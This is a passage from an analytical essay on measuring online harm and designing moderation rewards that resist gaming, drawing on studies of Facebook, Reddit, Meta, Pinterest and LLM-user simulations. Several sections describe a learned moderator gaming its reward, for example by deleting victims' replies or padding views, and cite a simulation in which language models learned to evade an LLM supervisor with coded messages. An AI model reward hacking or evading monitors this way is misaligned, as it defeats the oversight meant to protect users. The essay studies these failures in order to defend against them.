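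The high scores changed most. The texts were the openings of longer passages, and the original researchers had picked 25,000 passages from each quarter of the scale. After rescoring, only about 5,000 passages remained in the top quarter. A site that deleted everything above 0.75 would have deleted far fewer messages with the new version, and its operators could have mistaken this for an improvement in behaviour. The new scores may well have been more accurate, since Jigsaw retrained the model partly to fix known errors, but we still can't tell from them whether people changed.

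Comparisons between systems can also become unfair when the systems are scored at different times. This happened with HELM, a benchmark that ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. When the same text was rescored, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. HELM had been running for only about six months.

The paper recommends keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it regularly. If the scores change, the classifier must have changed. Nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective once it closes, but Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets. A site moving to another classifier could score the same snippets with the new one to estimate how much of any later fall in scores comes from the switch.

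### Whether people behave better after a removal

Disguise takes effort and loses readers, so probably not everyone chooses it. The best field evidence that automated removals improve behaviour comes from Facebook. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied a classifier for threats and incitement to violence, using 412 million public comments that adults in the United States wrote between June and August 2022. Facebook hides a comment that scores above one threshold unless the reader chooses to see all comments. If the comment scores above a second, higher threshold, Facebook deletes it and warns the writer.

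The study uses a method called regression discontinuity, which here means comparing comments just above a threshold with comments just below it. The two groups are nearly the same, but Facebook is much more likely to act on comments above the threshold, so any difference in what happens next is probably due to the action. The outcome is the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, which the study calls interventions.

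In the following week, users just below the deletion threshold averaged 13 comments and 0.23 interventions. The next table shows how much a deletion changed the totals for people who had not broken the rules recently.

| Days after the deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | −4.55 | −0.117 |
| 14 | −5.72 | −0.144 |
| 21 | −3.95 (not significant) | −0.196 |
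| 28 | −1.99 (not significant) | −0.192 |

People posted less at first and then seem to have gone back to posting as much as before, but Facebook still acted against them less often. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred them from breaking the rules without driving them away.

However, the study counts interventions, not harmful comments, so someone who learned to phrase threats in ways Facebook missed would also have fewer interventions. A drop of 0.117 is about one intervention for every nine users, so the whole effect could be explained if one user in nine had successfully disguised a single comment in the first week. At OpenWeb, about 9% of the people who got a warning apparently tried to trick the classifier, but they were editing a comment on the spot, and it isn't clear how many would have kept trying to trick it for weeks.

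The study does check for rewording. If users knew their scores, they might edit each comment until it fell just below the threshold, as in Ahmadi and colleagues' model, and an unusual number of comments would score in that range. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no sign of this, as they expected, because users don't see their scores. The check would also miss a disguise that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.2, because the comment would then be far below the threshold.

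The behavior of other people in the same thread is better evidence against disguise. Facebook gives them no sign when it deletes a comment, so they have no new reason to hide anything. In threads with up to 20 earlier comments, a deletion still reduced later interventions against other participants by 0.88. This suggests removing a threat can stop an argument from getting worse.

Part of this effect may come from shorter conversations. Counting everyone in these threads, including the writer of the deleted comment, a deletion led to 13.2 fewer comments and 0.95 fewer interventions. Similar threads just below the threshold later got 27.7 comments and 1.5 interventions. If interventions had fallen only in proportion to comments, they would have dropped by about 0.71, which is well within the margin of error for the estimated drop (0.30 to 1.59). So it isn't clear that the remaining comments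 were any better, but a shorter thread with fewer harmful comments still does less harm.

### Compliance on Reddit

A much larger study has a similar problem with its measure. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) followed Reddit users after 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. It found higher compliance after removals by bots than after removals by individual moderators or shared team accounts.

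Zhou and colleagues count users as compliant if they show neither self-censorship, which means posting much less than before, nor resistance, which means having an unusually large share of their later posts moderated. A user who keeps posting insults in a code that moderators miss therefore counts as compliant. Zhou and colleagues say that in earlier research it is unclear whether continued posting reflects "genuine norm compliance or strategic circumvention", but their own measure doesn't distinguish the two either.

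The advantage of bots is hard to interpret because a bot that applies the same rule every time may be easier to obey but also easier to evade. The study is also observational. If bots handle more of the simple violations, such as formatting mistakes, that alone would make it easier for people to comply after a bot removes their content.

Disguise is a less likely explanation when humans moderate the comments. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan et al., 2019) studies ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. Moderators can read the whole discussion, so a respelled insult or a thought split over several comments is unlikely to fool them for long.

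Someone who has just broken a rule may be in the middle of an argument and calm down anyway, so simply comparing people's behaviour before and after a removal would be misleading. Srinivasan and colleagues could separate the effect of the removal from the effect of having written the comment because moderators often take hours to remove a comment. Some people keep posting during that time, after breaking the rule but before facing any consequence.

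One study of a forum found that removing comments made people less likely to break the rules again soon afterwards, but found no evidence that it reduced toxic language. The forum's rules also cover other things, such as failing to challenge the original post, so people may have followed those rules better without becoming more polite. An average toxicity score could miss that improvement. The study's method works only for people active enough to post again before the moderators respond, and they may not react like everyone else.

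### People who leave

Some of the clearest evidence about users leaving comes from Reddit's "Great Ban" of June 2020, which closed around 2,000 communities for hate speech and other toxic content. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024) tracked what 16,540 regular members of 15 banned communities did elsewhere on Reddit and compared them with members of three large communities that stayed open.

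In the seven months after the ban, 15.6% of the affected users did not comment anywhere on Reddit, compared with 1.8% of the comparison group. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average. Some of the apparent improvement on Reddit as a whole could therefore come from users who stopped commenting. A score that covers only one site also can't include what users do elsewhere. Earlier research on other Reddit bans found that users who moved to new platforms generally became much less active, but that some became more toxic and radicalised.

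Users also varied widely around the 4.1% average. About 5% of the affected users became over 70% more toxic after the ban. Cima and colleagues think these users had limited impact because most of them didn't post more or get more attention than before. These users didn't try to keep their scores down, so a classifier would have caught them more easily than anyone who responded to the ban by learning a code.

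## Rewards that are harder to game

On the page of 1,000 messages in the previous section, the moderator ended up getting more reward for removing heated arguments than for removing disguised abuse. Suppose instead that people read every message and the reward is the negative of the share they judge harmful. The table shows how much each action would change the two rewards after users have adapted.

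| Reward | Remove 30 disguised harmful messages | Remove 50 heated messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minus the average score | +0.005 | +0.019 |
| Minus the share that people judge harmful | +0.030 | −0.003 |

The second reward favours the right action, because readers still recognise a respelled insult as an insult. But nobody can read every message on a large platform, so the reward would have to be based on a sample.

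### Labels on a random sample of views

Meta and YouTube already measure harm by sampling. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, reviewers label a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram, from which Meta estimates the percentage of all views that went to rule-breaking content. Meta counts views rather than posts because some posts reach far more people than others. YouTube's equivalent, the violative view rate, fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

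As a reward, this would be

R_views = −(harmful views in the sample) / (all views in the sample)

To game it, a writer has to fool the reviewers as well as the classifier. Misspellings rarely fool both, but a code known only to insiders or an old school nickname might. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* excludes such cases from the prevalence of bullying, which covers only what reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of context. Prevalence also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, so it would fall if bullies moved there.

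The figure can change even if users behave the same way. In late 2025, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because of a stricter rule on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. A moderator trained during such a change would lose reward without acting differently. Mixing old, already labelled items into each new sample would reveal the shift, just as rescoring old texts reveals a changed classifier.

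A learned moderator could also lower prevalence, the share of views that are harmful, by showing people more harmless posts. If 100 of 100,000 views are harmful, adding 25,000 harmless views lowers prevalence from 0.10% to 0.08%, although people see just as much abuse as before. Counting harmful views per user would remove this incentive.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose a platform wants to know whether prevalence really fell from 0.10% to 0.08% between two quarters. For a simple random sample, the number of views to label in each quarter is about

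n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.0010 and p₂ is 0.0008. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The required sample is about 350,000 views per quarter. Reviewers would expect to find about 353 harmful views in the first sample and 282 in the second, a gap of 71, when chance alone typically shifts the gap by about 25. With only 35,000 views per quarter, they would expect 35 and 28, a gap of 7, when chance alone typically shifts it by about 8.

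This assumes that the labels are perfect. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula for imperfect ones:

measured prevalence = r × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true prevalence, r is the share of harmful views that the labeller catches, and f is the share of harmless views that it wrongly calls harmful. If p is 0.10%, r is 90% and f is just 0.1%, the measured figure is 0.19%, and more than half of the "harmful" views are harmless. A true fall of 20% then looks like a fall of about 9%, and detecting it takes about 880,000 labels per quarter.

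Dobi and colleagues work at Pinterest, which has measured prevalence daily for over a year with language models as labellers. This cut the cost per label by about 95%. Pinterest also samples more efficiently, by picking posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a classifier's risk score. It then corrects for this, so a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. The samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. For one policy, 50,000 labels a day were enough to detect a weekly change of 6%. (Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence secret, so we can't compare this with the 350,000.)

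Disguised posts make this method's estimates less precise but don't bias them. A disguised post has a low risk score, so Pinterest rarely samples it but gives it a large weight when it does. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much worse at separating violations from other posts. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but its margin of error grew by 63%.

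The language model is a more serious weakness, because a disguise that fools a model used as a moderator, as many did in EvoHarmBench, could also fool one used as a labeller. Pinterest has people check some of the sampled posts. It also never uses these labels to remove anything, so users get no feedback on what fools the labeller. That protection would weaken if a moderation model were trained on the labels, because its removals would begin to reveal what the labeller flags.

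### When a score stands in for the labels

A moderator that tries hundreds of policies can't wait for 350,000 labels each time, so a platform may be tempted to go back to scores. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe how Pinterest uses scores in its experiments. It divides the classifier's scores into ranges and uses labelled samples to find what share of views in each range belongs to a category. It can then estimate the category's prevalence in any experiment from the share of views in each range, without new labels.

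In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out items that scored above a threshold, then estimated the effect in both ways.

| Category | Threshold | Fall according to labels | Fall according to scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.70 | 19% | 27% |
| Second | 0.10 | 24% | 36% |

The scores overstated the benefit of a filter that acted on the same scores, which is the direction Goodhart's law predicts. When Pinterest changed only a menu icon, neither method found a significant effect. Xu and colleagues read the filtering results as agreement in sign and magnitude, and the margins of error are wide enough that the gaps could be chance. They don't name the two categories, and their examples include recipes and gardening, so the gap could be different for abuse.

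Pinterest keeps updating the ranges with new labels, which would eventually correct for new ways of disguising insults. Until then, every insult that moved from a high range to a low one would count as an improvement.

### Conversations and histories

Scoring blocks of conversation is the natural way to catch insults split across messages. A block that contains every fragment of an insult gets a high score, so a moderator rewarded for low block scores gains reward by deleting a fragment. Under the average message score, it lost reward for doing so. Scoring blocks takes more computation and gives users less privacy.

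Users could respond by waiting until the next block or splitting the insult between two accounts. Worse, the moderator could lower the block's score by deleting the victim's reply, since people who are being bullied often reply angrily.

A user's history can reveal a pattern that no single block contains, such as a daily message to the same person. *Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (Milli, Pollacci and Guidotti, 2025) simulates two moderators. One responds to single toxic messages with a standard warning. The other waits until a user has sent several, then sends a warning suited to that user's personality. The second moderator reduced toxicity more, but the two differ in both timing and wording, so we can't tell whether using the history helped. The simulation also doesn't test rewording, because its users write no text. A message's toxicity is the average of its sender's scores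 for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

On a real platform, a user's history would also accumulate the classifier's mistakes. Someone whose dialect it wrongly scores as toxic would look like a repeat offender. Abusers could also escape their history by opening a new account.

### Reports and surveys

Readers understand codes that classifiers miss, and their reports revealed the disguised posts in EvoHarmBench. A reward could subtract a point for each report that a reviewer confirms.

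But reports are a poor measure of the amount of harm. Dobi and colleagues point out that many harms go unreported and that people don't report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed reports. A moderator rewarded for few reports could therefore show a hateful post mainly to people who agree with it, so that it gets plenty of views and hardly any complaints.

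People can also abuse reports. If 50 members of a forum agree to report someone they dislike, a reward based on unchecked reports pushes the moderator to remove harmless posts. Having reviewers confirm reports prevents much of this but takes their time, and a flood of false reports can delay the real ones. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones, after warning them. Weighting reports by each reporter's past accuracy would help too, although a patient group could build up a good record first.

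A survey is harder to flood because the platform chooses whom to ask. The platform could ask a random sample of users whether anyone had insulted or threatened them in the past week, and use the share who say yes as a penalty. This would pick up the nickname from school, since the target knows what it means. A survey also needs far fewer answers than a prevalence estimate needs labels, because the share of people who say yes would be higher than the prevalence. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 answers in each period.

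But people disagree about what counts as an insult, and many ignore surveys. An organised group that made up 1% of respondents could shift the result by up to one point, half the fall that the survey is supposed to detect. A moderator could also improve the result by letting the most frequent targets leave, because the next survey wouldn't reach them. To prevent this, the platform would have to keep surveying people who had recently left.

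### Whether targets stay

A reward can include retention directly, for example as the share of people targeted by abuse who are still active a month later. This is harder to game because rewording an insult doesn't make its target more likely to stay if it still hurts just as much. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen suggest that future moderators should learn to improve a community's long-term health, though they don't test this.

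People stay on a platform or leave it for many reasons besides abuse. Detecting a rise in retention from 80% to 82% would take about 6,000 targets of abuse in each group, and the platform has to identify them first. If it uses a classifier to do that, the measurement will leave out people abused in coded language. A moderator rewarded for retention could also promote arguments that people keep coming back to defend themselves in.

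Waiting a month also slows learning. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined how well Netflix could use two weeks of data to predict effects after two months. Of the changes Netflix would have adopted based on the prediction, 79% would also have passed the full test, but the prediction missed 35% of the changes that passed. A moderator trained on a prediction of retention would have a reason to game it, which Netflix's viewers did not, so the platform would still need to check actual retention.

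Another measure of later behaviour is whether an author breaks the rules again. But like Zhou and colleagues' compliance measure, it would count an author who has learned to hide insults as reformed. Measuring the target's later behaviour instead avoids this problem.

It also makes sense to measure abuse of likely targets separately. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analyzed almost eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress and found that violent threats rose steeply after Meta relaxed its moderation in 2025. Even if threats against those 100 people doubled, an average over billions of views might not visibly change.

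### Secret and random thresholds

A platform can make its score harder to learn by hiding the threshold or changing it at random. If it draws a threshold uniformly between 0.6 and 0.9 for each message, a message that scores 0.75 has a 50% chance of removal, so users can no longer post right up to a known limit.

A random threshold doesn't stop a disguise that lowers a message's score to 0.2. It can even help persistent writers: if the platform draws a new threshold for every attempt, someone who posts the same 0.75 message four times has a 94% chance of getting at least one copy through. To prevent this, the platform would have to use the same threshold for all similar messages from one person, and decide what counts as similar.

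Randomness also conflicts with users' right to an explanation. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give a clear and specific reason when they remove a post, and say whether they used automated means. They don't have to reveal the threshold. But if two people post the same sentence and the platform removes only one, the true explanation is chance, which gives the person whose post was removed nothing to correct or appeal. It would be fairer to randomise which posts get an extra human review and judge every post by the same rule.

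The platform has to hide from the moderator which views reviewers will label, so it should draw the sample after the moderator has acted. If the moderator could predict the sample, it could clean up those views and neglect the rest. Hiding the threshold from users does not constrain a moderator trained on R, because R doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Tests that keep changing

The platform can also hire people to evade its moderator. For DynaHate, a dataset published in 2021, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues asked trained annotators to write messages that would trick a hate speech classifier, then retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Four rounds produced about 40,000 messages, 54% of them hateful. Classifiers trained on the later rounds were harder for the annotators to trick.

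To turn this into a reward, a platform could add new test messages to the moderator's queue, hidden from users, and subtract points for each wrong decision. The harmless messages matter as much as the hateful ones, because without them the moderator could pass by removing everything odd. The platform could also add new disguises to the auditor's list, which the class-maximum repair depends on.

A test of this kind covers every form of evasion the testers think of, including split messages if they write whole conversations. It needs skilled people willing to write abuse as a job, and the test set goes out of date as users invent new codes. The moderator might also learn to recognise the testers' style and be careful only with their messages. As EvoHarmBench showed, training on more examples may barely help against a new search.

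### A price for removing harmless speech

Human labels alone don't stop a moderator from removing too much. With R_views, removing a post raises the expected reward whenever the post's chance of being harmful is higher than the current prevalence. If prevalence is 0.1%, removing posts with a 1% chance of being harmful raises the expected reward, even though 99 out of 100 of them are harmless.

A second term can fix this:

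R = −(harmful views) − λ × (views lost by wrongly removed posts)

The number λ sets how bad it is to lose a view of a harmless post compared with allowing a view of a harmful one. If a post has a probability p of being harmful, removing it is worthwhile only when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 1, the moderator needs to be more than 50% sure that the post is harmful, and with λ = 4, more than 80%. Choosing λ means deciding how much harmless speech a community will give up for safety, and the value should probably differ between threats and swearing.

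The second term requires a separate sample of removed posts, which Meta already takes. Meta's *Precision* defines precision as the percentage of the content Meta acted on that really broke its rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists it alongside prevalence, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in 12 was a mistake.

A reward based on precision would be easy to game. A moderator that makes 10 mistakes in 100 removals can raise its precision from 90% to 99% by also removing 900 pieces of obvious spam, without helping the 10 people it wronged. Counting the views lost to mistakes prevents this, though it still misses the people who avoid a subject because they expect their posts to be removed.

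Other combined rewards include more goals. Tessa and colleagues' simulated moderators also had to preserve activity and engagement, and Liu and colleagues rewarded sound reasoning as well as correct labels. Each added goal blocks one shortcut but adds another proxy, and the moderator can accept a small loss on a hard goal in exchange for a large gain on an easy one. A minimum standard for each goal would limit such exchanges.

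### Simulations with language models as users

No known study has trained the same moderator on several of these rewards and compared how much harm remained. Simulations that use language models as users could make this comparison cheaply, and a few existing ones come close to doing so.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, trained a recommender on simulated users of X who were discussing abortion law. Its reward for showing someone a post was

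reward = (difference in opinion / 2) × engagement × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity)

where toxicity is the Perspective score of the reader's reaction. The recommender earns most when people with opposite views interact politely, and nothing if the reaction scores 0.25 or more. Because the factors multiply, it can't make up for a toxic reaction with more engagement. The share of interactions between opposing sides rose from 4% to 56%, and average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. With a different learning method, UCB, the share rose to 50% but toxicity also rose, to 0.063. Huang and colleagues compared learning methods, not rewards, and an insult in code would have counted as a polite reaction.

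Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, compared warnings and bans. They ran each simulation with and without moderation to see what every user would otherwise have written. They used Perspective both to trigger moderation, at a threshold of 0.6, and to measure the result. A standard warning changed the sum of all toxicity scores by between −6% and +5%. Warnings adapted to each user's personality did somewhat better, reducing the sum by up to 11%.

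The strictest ban, which removed users after their second toxic message, cut the sum of toxicity scores by about half but also removed 45% of all content. If the remaining 55% had about 48% of the original toxicity, the average score per message fell by only about 13%. The ban was barely better than chance at separating toxic messages from the rest. A reward based on the sum would strongly favour this ban, but one that also penalised the loss of harmless messages might not.

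The users in this simulation had no goal of evading moderation, but *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated users with that goal can learn to do it. Two language models had to exchange forbidden information, such as the details of an illegal pet sale, while a keyword filter and GPT-4o-mini checked for violations. The models used records of how they had been caught to revise their strategies between conversations. Over 50 rounds, they talked for longer without detection and interpreted each other's messages more accurately. They still did poorly when the secret was a four-digit number, which offers fewer natural hints than a pet such as a parrot.

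The supervisor in this simulation never learned, and the users were trading rather than insulting anyone. A useful test of rewards would give such users a target to insult and let the moderator learn too. The simulated target could report whether it understood each insult, but people would have to check a sample of these reports, because a model may recognise a code that a person would miss, or miss one that a person would recognise.

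Users can also adapt by changing which posts they reshare. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) fitted a simpler simulation to about 820,000 Italian posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines, then banned the five users whom a detection method ranked as the worst spreaders of unreliable content. Deleting these users' posts from a finished run lowered the daily share of unreliable content by 7.5 percentage points. Banning them during the run lowered it by only 5.9 points, because the remaining users reshared other unreliable posts. Adaptation therefore erased about 21% of the expected benefit, and about 12% with the second-best detection method. A reward tested only on old data is likely to look more effective than it is.

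### Where a message score is still useful

Reviewers can still use a message-level score to choose what to read first. If they have time for 500 messages a day, sorting by score will usually bring them more abuse than picking at random. They should also get some messages at random, since a queue sorted by score never shows them abuse disguised well enough to score low. Their decisions on the random messages can then be used in the reward.

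A score can also prompt a warning before someone posts, or select conversations for a slower model to read in full. A mistake then wastes a minute of a reviewer's time or makes a writer click once more, and nobody has to treat the score as a measure of harm. Pinterest's sampling also corrects for the score's influence on the sample, so a bad score only makes the estimate less precise.

Users will still try to lower their scores if a high score brings a warning or a review. The platform has to avoid training software to lower scores or rewarding staff for doing so. If a manager's bonus depends on how many warnings the site sends or how short the review queue is, the score becomes a target again, even though no software was trained to lower it.
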